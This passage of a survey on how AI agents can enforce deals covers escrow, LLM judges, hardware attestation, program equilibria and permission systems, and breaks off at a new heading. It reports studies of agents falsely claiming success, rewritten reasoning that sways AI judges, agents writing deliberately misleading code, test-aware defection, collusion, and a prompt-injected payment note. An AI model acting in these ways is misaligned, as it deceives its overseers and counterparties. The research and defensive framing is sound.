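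*TrustedARI* (Li, Li et al., 2026) adapts this idea to metered services. Many agents reach models and tools through a router, a company that forwards their requests and charges for usage. In *TrustedARI*, the agent and the router jointly act as one customer of the service. Only the agent can read the response, but it has to report the usage figure in it, with a zero-knowledge proof that the figure is genuine. The proof lets the router collect the right fee and reveals nothing else about the response.

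Connecting to a new service took 1 to 7.4 seconds and about 134 MB of traffic, after 6 to 28 seconds of preparation. Each request then took an average of 1.3 seconds of computation and 43 MB of traffic, far too much for a one-cent forecast. The design also assumes that the service is honest. The proof shows only how many tokens the service billed for, so a model provider could still bill for more hidden reasoning tokens than it used.

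### Paying and punishing evaluators

In the standard of Crapis and colleagues, the evaluator's verdict on submitted work is final. The evaluator can attach a reason or a fingerprint of its evidence to help others audit its record. Careful evaluation also costs money. If someone who earns 30 an hour spends 20 minutes checking the dataset, the check costs 10, a quarter of the provider's profit.

A provider with nothing to deliver would pay an evaluator up to 100 for a false acceptance. In the online discussion of the standard, one contributor describes evaluators who put up a stake, serve a warm-up period and get jobs at random, so that a buyer can't choose a friendly one. If only one false verdict in five is detected, the stake must be 500 to deter a bribe of 100. But someone still has to decide that the verdict was false, and the parties have to trust that second judge.

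### Language models as judges

A language model can evaluate work in seconds. The judge in CT-Bench rarely approved a move by mistake, but it only had to decide whether an agreement covered a move in a board game.

A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to deterrence. If nine in ten deliveries are good, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but deters nobody, because p and q are both zero. *Beyond Task Completion* reports that its judge was 89.3% accurate in a manual check of 150 assessments, but p and q can't be worked out from that figure alone.

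*D3-Gym* (2026), a collection of data-analysis tasks, gives enough detail to estimate p and q. A GPT-5.2 judge agreed with one of the researchers on 48 of 52 outputs, and all four disagreements were wrongful rejections, so p = 1 and q is about 0.13. At those rates, the price alone would deter breach in the dataset job, but an honest provider would lose an average of 13 of its 40 profit. The sample contained just over 20 bad outputs, so the true p may be lower.

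Model judges were much worse at detecting agents that falsely claimed success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) measured this by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random true one. Random guessing scores 0.5. On tau2-bench, a test of agents, none of the five judges exceeded 0.65 with any prompt. That corresponds to a p − q of roughly 0.3 at best, so the forfeit in the dataset job would have to be 200. Giving the judges the full task specification didn't help. On another test, AppWorld, a specialised detector scored 0.953, while GPT-4o scored at most 0.537. The judges tended to treat a long series of actions as evidence of finished work, even when those actions had changed nothing.

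*Catching One in Five* (2026) reports a similar weakness in judges of agents that handle real transactions. It distinguishes faults visible in a single turn from those that depend on the state of the whole conversation, and recommends correcting a judge's quality scores using the judge's measured miss rate. An escrow could use the same rate to set deposits.

A provider can also sway an AI judge through the reasoning it submits. *Gaming the Judge* (2026) took 800 recorded runs by web agents and rewrote the agents' stated reasoning without changing their actions. When the rewrites described progress that hadn't happened, GPT-4o and GLM-4.1V accepted failed runs 20 to 30 percentage points more often. Rewrites that only made the tone more confident raised acceptance by 5 to 10 points. In one run, the agent had booked from 31 March instead of 30 March. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged the run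 a failure, but reversed its verdict when the reasoning was changed to give the right date.

An explicit warning not to trust the agent's reasoning reduced the increase from 27 points to 18 for GPT-4o and from 7.5 to 3 for o4-mini. Greater resistance often meant rejecting more successful runs. Suppose a judge in the dataset job starts with p − q = 0.7, and manipulation lowers p by 0.27. The necessary forfeit rises from 86 to 140, so an escrow that worked without a deposit now needs one of 40. It is probably safer to withhold the provider's account of its work and give the judge only the terms, the file and any test results, though the file may still contain text written to influence the judge.

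Several judges can do better than one. In the same online discussion, a developer describes a panel of Claude, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek that rejected a job after two of the models had confirmed it and one had found too little evidence. Suppose each judge catches 70% of breaches and wrongly rejects 10% of good work, and their errors are independent:

| Rule | p | q | p − q |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
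| Reject if at least two of three reject | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.76 |
| Reject if any of three rejects | 0.97 | 0.27 | 0.70 |

The majority rule is better for both deterrence and honest providers. The real gain is probably smaller, because models share many weaknesses, so text that misleads one may mislead all three. But GPT-4o and even GPT-5.2 are well behind the models available in December 2026, which may judge better than these results suggest.

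### Claims that stand unless someone objects

When most providers deliver what they promised, judging every job is wasteful. In a system like UMA's, which prediction markets use, someone makes a claim and puts up a bond. The claim stands if nobody objects within a set period, often a few hours. A challenger has to match the bond, and holders of UMA's token then vote on which side is right.

Kleros, another service, draws jurors at random from people who have staked its token. Jurors who vote with the majority gain at the expense of those who don't, so each juror has a reason to vote the way they expect the others to. The designers hope that the truth is the easiest answer for jurors to converge on. The losing side can pay a higher fee to appeal to a jury about twice as large.

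Suppose the provider in the dataset job claims delivery with a bond of 50, jurors are right 90% of the time, and a challenge costs the buyer 20 in fees. If the dataset didn't arrive, the buyer gains an average of 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 50 − 20 = 110 by challenging. If it did arrive, the buyer loses an average of 50 by challenging. The buyer therefore challenges only false claims, and honest providers rarely have to defend their claims before a jury.

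If the bond is half the price and the other figures stay the same, challenging a false claim doesn't pay on jobs priced below about 15. A provider can then cheat openly on those jobs, because p is zero however good the jurors are.

Larger sums create the opposite problem, because they make votes worth buying. In March 2025 UMA's voters settled a bet on the prediction market Polymarket as though Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, when it had not. Critics blamed a large token holder who had reportedly cast about a quarter of the votes.

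### Can the parties do without a judge?

Double-deposit contracts try to make the two parties judge honestly by threatening both. In the version that Goharshady analyses, which the BitHalo project introduced, the buyer would lock up 200 for the dataset job and the provider 100. After the delivery deadline, each declares whether the dataset arrived. If they disagree, the contract destroys all 300. These are the changes in each side's money (the buyer's first), leaving out the value of the dataset and the cost of the work:

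| | Provider declares "delivered" | Provider declares "not delivered" |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer declares "delivered" | −100, 100 | −200, −100 |
| Buyer declares "not delivered" | −200, −100 | 0, 0 |

If each side expects the other to tell the truth, it does best by telling the truth too. This argument assumes that both sides declare at once, but on a blockchain the side that declares second can read the first side's declaration.

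Whichever party records its declaration on the ledger first can therefore cheat the other. The provider can send nothing and immediately declare "delivered". The buyer then loses 100 if it agrees and 200 if it tells the truth, so it agrees, and the provider collects 100 for no work. Similarly, the buyer can declare "not delivered" once it has the dataset, and the provider loses a further 100 if it objects.

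Commit-and-reveal protects sealed price offers, which agents want to hide, but it doesn't solve this problem. A provider extorting a buyer wants the buyer to know what it has declared, so it can send the buyer the secret behind its fingerprint. The contract could punish that by giving all the money to a party that submits the other's secret early. The provider could respond by locking 1,000 in another contract, which returns the money only if the hidden declaration was "delivered". The buyer would then know the declaration without knowing the secret.

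Goharshady extends this attack to every escrow of this kind. Let m be the most that either side can gain or lose in the escrow. The seller sets up two further contracts:

1. One holds 2m + 1 and returns it only if the seller follows the strategy of claiming delivery.
2. The other holds 4m + 3 and pays it to the buyer if the seller follows one strategy in the first contract and a different one in the escrow.

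These losses would exceed anything the seller could earn by backing down, so the buyer knows the seller won't. In the dataset job, m is 200, and the provider would need to lock up 401 and 803, all of which it later recovers. According to the theorem, no contract between only two rational parties can secure the sale of a physical good if the blockchain can run arbitrary programs.

The proof also assumes that the escrow:

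- has separate phases for setting up, delivering and settling;
- gives both sides a reason to keep taking part;
- ends by a fixed time;
- moves exactly the price if both agree that the item arrived, and nothing if both agree that it didn't;
- leaves the buyer worse off than paying if they disagree;
- limits what each side can win or lose.

Dropping the rule on disagreement would stop this attack, but a buyer could then take the item and dispute it at no extra cost. The theorem concerns physical goods, though the same reasoning seems to apply to a dataset whose quality the contract can't check. The reasoning doesn't apply when a program can verify the item.

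The assumption most open to question for AI agents is that the buyer gives in. Extortion would be unprofitable if the provider could verify in advance that the buyer's agent always tells the truth, even when that costs the buyer another 100. Otherwise the buyer and provider need a third party, whose role can be very small. Goharshady suggests someone who receives the package and answers only whether it contains the right item.

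### Remote attestation

If the job consists of running a known program, hardware can replace part of the judge's work. A trusted execution environment is a protected area in which a processor keeps a program's memory encrypted and separate from the rest of the machine. Remote attestation is a signed statement by the processor of which program it is running there. In AMD's version, which Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, describe, it works roughly as follows:

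1. The buyer and provider agree on a program, and the buyer calculates its fingerprint.
2. The provider loads the program, and a security processor on the chip takes a fingerprint of what it loaded.
3. The buyer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider can't reuse an old report. The program adds this number and its own public key to the request for a report.
4. The security processor signs the report with a key that it derives from values AMD fixed in the chip during manufacture.
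5. The buyer checks the signature against AMD's certificates and compares the two fingerprints.
6. The buyer encrypts its data so that only the holder of that public key can read it.

A valid report shows that a genuine AMD chip loaded exactly that program. The program may still work badly or have a flaw that an attacker can exploit. The machine's operator can switch the program off at any time, so attestation can't guarantee delivery. The buyer also has to trust AMD and anyone with physical access to the server.

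Attestation may not establish which machine the buyer is connected to. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes attacks in which a customer verifies a legitimate server, then encrypts its data for a compromised one. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and other researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented these attacks.

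### Attacks on the hardware

KU Leuven (2025) announced an attack called Battering RAM, which uses a device placed between the processor and its memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes such a device built for under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. Later attacks included StackWarp (CISPA, 2026) and DDRop (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026). Fabricked (Tom's Hardware, *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked*) and Mior (XCA, 2026) need no physical access. Another attack, Skyfall, became public in the same week as Mior (The Hacker News, *Confidential Computing*).

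| Public since | Attack | What the attacker needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Battering RAM | Physical access | Extracts secrets on Intel and AMD |
| October 2025 | TEE.fail | Physical access | Forges reports on Intel, extracts a program's signing keys on AMD |
| January 2026 | StackWarp | Control of the server's software | Runs the attacker's code inside protected AMD machines |
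| April 2026 | Fabricked | Control of the server's software | Changes protected memory and forges reports on AMD |
| September 2026 | DDRop | Control of the software and brief physical access | Defeats memory protection on both, forges reports on Intel |
| November 2026 | Mior | Control of the server's software and firmware | Changes protected memory and forges reports on AMD |
| November 2026 | Skyfall | Control of the server's software | Reads protected data on AMD |

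Manufacturers can often fix the software attacks. AMD had updates dated August 2026 for Mior and Skyfall and planned to send further firmware to server makers in November and December. The physical attacks are harder to fix. *TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to memory encryption that always turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which only new hardware can change. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) treats such attacks as out of scope.

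That position makes sense for a customer who trusts their cloud company to guard the building. It makes much less sense if the provider keeps the server at home, because the provider gains from a forged report and has the access needed to produce one. The DDRop device costs under $200, so a provider that saves $60 on every job it fakes would recover the cost after four jobs. Chuang and colleagues note that some blockchain projects now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors. These checks make forgery harder, but the parties again have to trust whoever runs the data centre.

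### A402

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A402*, published in March 2026, combine attestation with a payment that the provider can't collect without releasing its result. The buyer first locks money in a payment channel, an arrangement that lets two parties make many payments and record only the opening and closing balances on a blockchain. A program called the vault manages the channel for the buyer. The vault and the provider's service both run in protected hardware and check each other's attestation reports. Each request then goes through four steps:

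1. **Lock.** The vault sets aside the price and sends the request.
2. **Execute.** The provider's program runs the request and encrypts the result with a new secret number t. It sends the encrypted result with an incomplete signature on the payment.
3. **Authorise.** The vault checks the incomplete signature and signs its own approval.
4. **Reveal.** The provider sends t, and the vault decrypts the result and credits the payment. If the vault doesn't respond, the provider can complete its signature and collect on the blockchain.

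Collecting on the blockchain also reveals t, because A402 uses an adaptor signature. The incomplete signature contains a number ŝ, and the complete one contains

s = ŝ + t.

Once the provider publishes s, the vault calculates t = s − ŝ and decrypts the result. The adaptor signature therefore ties payment to delivery. The protected hardware also ties payment to execution, because the provider's program produces the incomplete signature only after running the request.

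On one large server, the prototype handled up to 2,875 requests a second and took about 340 to 370 milliseconds for each. That time includes a fixed 200-millisecond delay in place of a real service, so the test measured the payment system and not useful computation. The researchers put the blockchain fees for 100 requests at $3.35, compared with $95.02 for separate x402 payments on Ethereum. At the fees of early December 2026, the same operations would cost about 5 cents and $1.35 respectively, and x402 payments on Base cost less still.

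The provider still bears some risk. It does the work before the vault authorises payment, so if the vault's connection fails then, the provider receives nothing and the buyer can't read the result. This hardly matters for a forecast, but it would cost the provider of the dataset 60. A buyer can also try to close the channel with an outdated balance. The provider has only a limited time to submit the newer one, so it has to stay online or have someone watch the blockchain for it.

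More seriously, Li and colleagues exclude flaws in the protected hardware from their guarantees. Their prototype uses AMD SEV-SNP, on which Fabricked and Mior can forge reports. A provider with a forged report could sign for payment without running the request.

Even with perfect hardware, A402 guarantees only that the agreed program produced the result. A program can run exactly as published and still forecast the weather badly, or delete every customer with an unusual name from a dataset. The buyer has to find out beforehand whether the program is worth paying for, perhaps by testing it on data the buyer has already cleaned. Testing is reasonable for a service the buyer will use thousands of times, but it works poorly for a one-off job, where it may take as much work as checking the finished dataset.

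## Agents that commit by showing their code

Escrow needs someone to hold the money and usually someone to judge the work. Two agents may need neither if each can read the other's decision rule before acting and base its own action on that rule.

Game theorists study such arrangements as program games, in which each player submits a computer program instead of choosing an action. Each program reads the other's code and returns an action, and the two actions determine the payoffs. *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) defines a program equilibrium as a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one. The idea relies on John von Neumann's point, made in the 1940s, that a program is both a set of instructions and data that other programs can read.

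The examples below use the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs from *CoopEval*. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0.

### Cooperating with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the other player's program with its own text, cooperates if the two are identical, and defects otherwise. When both players submit this program, both cooperate and each gets 2. A player that submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. The game is played only once, and no third party judges or punishes anyone.

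In an interview with Daniel Filan (2026), *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, Oesterheld, who researches such programs at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the comparison fails if one program has an extra space or words the same rule differently, for example as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate". Two players who both want to cooperate then defect on each other and get 1 each. So companies that build their agents separately would have to agree on the exact text in advance.

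Looser comparisons of code are easy to fool. Filan and Oesterheld describe tournaments in which many entries searched the opponent's code for particular words. Oesterheld recalls that the winning entry in an early tournament contained such words and defected anyway.

People also make conditional commitments without software. *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* gives the example of shops that promise to match any competitor's price. A rival then gains little by undercutting them, so all the shops can keep prices high at their customers' expense. Legal contracts also make each side's obligation depend on the other's. In 2010 Adam Kalai and colleagues modelled such promises as commitment devices that respond to one another. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, explain that this model lets the players pick their devices at random and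 choose whether to reveal them.

### Cooperating on proof

A more robust program responds to what its opponent will do, regardless of how the opponent's code is written. It searches for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if it finds one, and defects otherwise. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied such programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). Critch and colleagues analyse a version called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which considers only proofs of at most k characters.

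DUPOC cooperates only if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate. As long as the proof system proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit DUPOC by defecting while it cooperates.

The limit k can change whether a program cooperates. Critch and colleagues illustrate this with the mirror-image program CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. With a limit of 10 characters, CUPOD cooperates even with a program that always defects, because no proof of the defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

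It is less obvious what happens when DUPOC plays against itself. Each copy cooperates only after proving that the other will, and the other is waiting for a proof about the first. One might expect both searches to fail. In fact, both copies cooperate if k is large enough, because of a result in logic that Martin Löb published in 1955. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, sets out the argument for a version without the limit. With the limit, it goes roughly like this:

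1. Let P be the statement "both programs cooperate". If P had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof it needs and cooperate, so P would be true.
2. The first step follows from the text of the programs. The proof system can therefore prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove this statement about P can also prove P.
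4. A proof of P therefore exists. Once k is large enough, both programs find what they need and cooperate.

The proof of the third step, the surprising one, uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then P is true." Suppose that L is provable. The system can then also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of P. By the second step, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true, which is L. This reasoning proves L, so L is provable and P is true.

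Nobody knows how large k has to be for a standard proof system, and Levine lists this as an open problem. Trying every string of up to k characters would also take far too long for any useful k, so researchers work out the results mathematically instead of running the programs.

For large k, two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, by the same argument with P as "both programs defect". Results like this can be hard to predict. CUPOD cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects, so it might seem more likely than DUPOC to cooperate with itself.

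*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) shows that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates when the two meet, settling a question that Critch and colleagues had left open. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout one program produces the other. In the paper's proof system, the same swap turns any proof into an equally long proof of the swapped statement, so the two programs must take opposite actions. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so it must be the one that defects.

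Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The project took about two months, and Claude models wrote most of its 159,000 lines. The researchers also found a mistake in an example from Critch and colleagues, about a program that defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues had expected the program to cooperate with an opponent that always cooperates. Löb's theorem implies that it defects against everyone once its proof-search limit is large enough. Since specialists can misjudge a program of a few lines, a company should be wary of letting a program control its money without a checked proof of what the program will do.

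### Cooperating after a simulation

A program can also find out what its opponent will do by running the opponent's code, but two programs that run each other never finish. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this with a program that cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move.

When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first, and so on until one cooperates straight away. The others in the chain copy that choice, so both players always cooperate. The chain contains 1/ε runs on average, or 10 if ε is 0.1.

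Suppose that one player submits a program that always defects. The simulating program cooperates with it with probability ε, which gives the defector 3, and otherwise defects, which gives it 1. The defector's average payoff is

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

A program that always cooperates earns 2, and one that defects with probability d earns 2 − d(1 − 2ε). So as long as ε is at most 0.5, defecting always or some of the time earns no more than cooperating.

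This is the deterrence condition (p − q)F ≥ g in a different setting. The forfeit F is the opponent's cooperation, which is worth 2, and the gain g from defecting is 1. A defector loses the forfeit with probability p = 1 − ε and a cooperator never loses it (q = 0), so 2(1 − ε) must be at least 1. In the dataset job, the buyer gains 100 by not paying but loses a dataset it values at 150, so ε can be at most one third. The provider gains 60 and forfeits 100, so its limit on ε is 0.4. If both programs use an ε of one third, each decision takes three runs on average.

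Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, prefer simulation to proof because it works even on programs that are hard to interpret. Simulation also treats any two programs the same if they behave alike.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains how proof-based and simulation-based programs can cooperate with each other. If there were a short enough proof that the simulating program cooperates, the proof-based program would find it and cooperate, and the simulating program would copy that choice. Löb's theorem then implies that such a proof exists. Two companies could therefore choose different methods and still reach an agreement, which isn't possible with the copy-checking program.

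DUPOC and the simulating program cooperate with a program that always cooperates and get 2, when they could defect and get 3. The same note describes a more selective program that also requires proof that its opponent usually defects against a program that always defects. This condition makes it unprofitable to submit a program that always cooperates.

### More than two players

Simulation becomes much harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts an average of 2(1 − ε) new ones. When ε = 0.1, that average is 1.8, so the tenth generation contains about 357 simulations on average, and the process may never end.

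Simulating one opponent at random keeps the number of simulations down but can hide who is to blame. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 points or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can punish one of them by moving 3 points to the other. If player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 is cheating or retaliating against player 3, so it doesn't know which of them to punish.

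Cooper and colleagues get around this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds they simulate. Each program can then simulate all the others on a shortened list, so the process ends. Simulating programs that share a list can reach any achievable outcome that leaves every player strictly better off than if the others did their best to punish it. Without a shared list, they cannot support some agreements that copy-checking programs can. Real agents would therefore need a source of random numbers that none of them controls.

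### Too many possible agreements

Programs can support much more than simple cooperation. A player's threat point is the most it can secure when all the others try to hold its payoff down. Tennenholtz proves that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can achieve it and nobody gets less than their threat point. Results like this are called folk theorems, and they usually concern games that players repeat many times, but this one holds for a game played once.

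The proof extends the copy-checking program. Every player submits the same text, which lists what each player should do and how the others should punish that player if its program differs from the text. A player that departs from the agreement then gets at most its threat point.

In the dataset job, each side's threat point is 0, because either side can refuse to perform and the worst the other can do is refuse too. In one equilibrium, the buyer always pays and the provider always delivers, so they earn 50 and 40. In another, the provider always delivers but the buyer pays only 60% of the time, so the buyer averages 90 and the provider 0. In a third, the buyer always pays but the provider delivers only two thirds of the time, so the buyer averages 0 and the provider 60, and a third of the possible gain is lost. Programs that always breach are also an equilibrium.

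The theorem doesn't explain how the players settle on one of these. If each submits the text that suits it best, the texts don't match and both end up with 0. Showing code makes an agreement binding, but the agents still have to bargain over which agreement to adopt.

Duclaux and colleagues studied which equilibrium a population might reach. They took eight short programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and programs that always cooperate or always defect, and calculated what each earns against the others. Mutual cooperation was worth 2, mutual defection 0, and a lone defector got 3 while its opponent lost 1. The equilibria fell into three groups, with average payoffs of 2, 1.5 and 0. They then simulated populations in which programs that earned more became more common. Every population they tried ended in full cooperation. In most, DUPOC survived alongside the program that always cooperates and one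 that resembles tit for tat.

This is encouraging, but the result depends partly on the choice of programs. When the researchers used ten programs instead of eight, 97.5% of populations reached full cooperation. Some of the outcomes also depend on an unsolved question about the length of proofs. If the answer is the opposite of what Duclaux and colleagues assumed, 95.9% of populations with the eight programs reach full cooperation. Two companies making a single deal also lack the chance to learn that these populations had over a long series of games.

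### How much each side has to see

An agent will often know something about its opponent, such as which company built it or how it behaved in tests, without having its exact code. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a probability for each of the eight programs it might face. The program cooperates if those it would cooperate with have a total probability of at least α. A higher α makes it more cautious.

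The researchers then varied transparency, the share of the uncertainty about the opponent that the information removes. The information reflected either how similarly programs behave or how similar their code is. At each level of caution, full cooperation became possible at a sharp threshold. With α = 0.8, there was no cooperative equilibrium when the information removed 47% of the uncertainty, but at 48% there was one, and every simulated population reached it.

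Less cautious programs needed less information. With α = 0.5, the threshold was 14% for information about behaviour and 7% for information about code, while with α = 1 only full transparency was enough. Duclaux and colleagues see this partly as a warning, because agents that are supposed to check each other's work could use the same knowledge to collude.

These percentages don't translate directly to real agents, because each program in the experiment had the information that its opponent was one of eight programs. A more general result from Duclaux and colleagues probably matters more in practice. They prove that if each player can change what its program does without changing what the other side sees, the players' information makes no difference and the possible outcomes are the same as in the original game, provided that neither player picks its program at random. In the Prisoner's Dilemma,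 that means mutual defection.

Testing an agent before a deal is unreliable if the agent can tell a test from the real transaction, because it can cooperate in every test and then defect when the deal is real. The simulating program avoids this problem in theory because its opponent receives the same input whether the run is simulated or real.

### What language models wrote

All of this assumes that somebody can write and read such programs. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models could. They gave the models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In some versions, they removed the comments and hid the class names, or replaced every name with a meaningless string.

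| Correct predictions | Original code | Class names hidden | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 85.9% | 83.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |

Replacing the names made little difference to the better models, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. Strategies that involved chance were harder to predict.

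Suppose an agent in the dataset job cooperates only with programs its model classifies as cooperative, and the model is right 84% of the time about both cooperative and uncooperative programs. Then p − q is 0.68, just above the two thirds needed to keep the buyer honest. However, the study doesn't report the two error rates separately, and nobody wrote these strategies to fool a reader.

In a second experiment, copies of Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each pair played ten matches of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, of ten rounds each. Before a match, each agent saw its opponent's previous program and the history so far, then described a strategy in words and turned it into Python. The program could read the opponent's current code while it ran. The researchers gave the agents one of three goals: to maximise their score, to maximise it cooperatively, or to maximise it using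 deception where that helped.

The agents also played the Coin Game, in which two players collect coins on a grid. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

GPT-4o classified the programs. Cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against exploitation and sometimes copied their opponent's approach. Deceptive agents tried hardest to exploit weaknesses and were the only ones that regularly wrote programs meant to mislead. The purely selfish agents mixed defence with exploitation.

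Deceptive agents did not earn much more than their opponents, and selfish agents did best in the Coin Game. Every type of agent generally earned the most when paired with cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other types. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which successful types spread, selfish agents took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma the population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents.

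One deceptive agent planned to disguise a Coin Game program that predicted its opponent's next move, using a decoy function, bland names and a comment describing the program as a slightly improved version of a simple rule. The finished code had only the bland names, and a reader who traced it could still work out what it did. The agent could make its strategy harder to understand but couldn't show a false one, because the program it showed was the one that played.

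The experiment is only weak evidence that reading code produces cooperation, because repeated play can support cooperation without any access to code. The programs examined their opponent's code most in the first match and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat, which need only the history of play.

A smaller test is more relevant to the problem of the extra space. Two copies of DeepSeek-V3 independently wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar programs, without agreeing on an exact text. Over ten games of 20 rounds, they cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After rounds in which both had cooperated, both cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. Playing repeated rounds may have helped here too.

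All the models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones are much better at reading and writing code. That should make honest programs easier to verify, but may also make deceptive ones harder to spot.

### From programs to deployed agents

Most deployed agents' behaviour comes from a model's weights, the numbers set during training, rather than from a short program that anyone could read. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, point out that another agent can't make sense of these numbers, and that different weights can produce the same behaviour. Cooper and colleagues add that proving anything about the output of a large neural network may be impossible.

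Simulating another agent doesn't require understanding its weights, but it requires the means to run it, including its model, prompt, memory and tools. Few companies would hand these over. A provider that learns from the buyer's prompt that the dataset is worth 150 to the buyer has a strong incentive to raise its price from 100.

Running on the same model isn't enough either, since the two agents' prompts may give them opposite instructions. Cooper and colleagues suggest treating the prompts as the programs and the model as the machine that runs them. Two agents on the same model could then exchange prompts, but each would need the other's complete prompt and memory. If the buyer can add a hidden line that tells its agent not to pay, the provider has no more assurance of payment than it had before the exchange.

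An agent must run the same code it shows. Otherwise, a provider could display a fair program and run a different one. Remote attestation can guard against this, and so can running the program as a smart contract. The program must also control the outcome. If the buyer's agent can still decide not to pay after the buyer's program returns "pay", showing the program doesn't commit the buyer to paying.

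These requirements suggest a more practical arrangement, in which a model writes a short program and gives it control of one decision:

1. **Write.** Each agent turns its principal's instructions into a program that reads the other side's program and decides whether to perform. The program doesn't need to contain private information, such as the highest price the buyer would accept.
2. **Exchange.** The agents read and test each other's programs. They can revise their own until an agreed time, after which neither can change anything.
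3. **Hand over control.** The buyer locks up its 100 so that only its program can release or return it. The provider does the same with the key to an encrypted dataset.
4. **Run.** The programs read each other and decide, and the results take effect without further approval from either agent.

Lin and colleagues have tested part of this process. In their method, a language model reads the other player's program, writes the best reply it can, and improves it using game scores and automatic tests. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a grid game where players gather food together. The results support the idea that models can adapt to each other through code. But because players in games like these mostly want the same thing, the results don't show that models would write programs that resist a profitable breach.

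Like other automatic devices, a short program handles unexpected cases badly. If the buyer's program has no rule for a dataset that arrives in two parts, it may withhold payment for good work. The arrangement also works best for things a program can hold, such as money or a key. The provider must still spend 60 on cleaning the data before there is anything to encrypt, and the buyer still needs some way to judge the file.

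## Permission systems and proof-checked actions

A permission system is software that checks an agent's actions before they run and blocks those outside its granted authority. It makes some breaches impossible, whereas a penalty only makes them expensive. Suppose the buyer in the dataset job sends the provider raw customer records to clean, and the provider promises not to pass them on. If a rival would pay 300 for the records, a penalty has to put at least 300 at risk to deter the sale, and more if detection is poor. No penalty is needed if a permission system stops the provider's agent from sending the records to anyone except the buyer.

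### From request to refusal

A language model only produces text. The software around it, known as the harness, reads a request such as "send 100 to this account" and carries it out. Each such request is a tool call, and a permission system checks it before the harness acts. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe a system of this kind, developed mainly at Google. Suppose a user asks an agent to refund the person who sent money last week:

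1. Before the agent starts, a separate language model turns the user's request into a policy. It sees only the request and the descriptions of the tools, so a malicious email can't influence it.
2. The policy lets the agent list recent transactions and then send money, but only to a sender and for an amount that appear in last week's transactions.
3. The agent reads the transactions. One of them contains a note telling it to send 500 to some other account, and the agent proposes that payment.
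4. The system compares the proposal with the policy and with the transactions it has recorded. The account isn't among the senders, so the payment doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason.
5. The agent proposes the correct refund, and the harness makes the payment.

Checking a call against rules written in code takes less than a millisecond. But writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds on a set of long tasks, and the whole task took 679 seconds instead of 548.

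Telling the model what it may do is no substitute for such a check. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) reports that models given an explicit list of permitted tools in their instructions didn't reliably keep to it, and that a proxy that hid the other tools from the models reduced unauthorised calls to zero. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that 5 of 14 policy layers in commercial use still rely on the model's cooperation, and that rules written by ordinary users have the weakest enforcement. An audit described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found that three agent frameworks all limited which tools an agent could use, but none checked the values in a call by default, so an agent permitted to pay 100 could also pay 10,000.

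### Spending caps and scoped credentials

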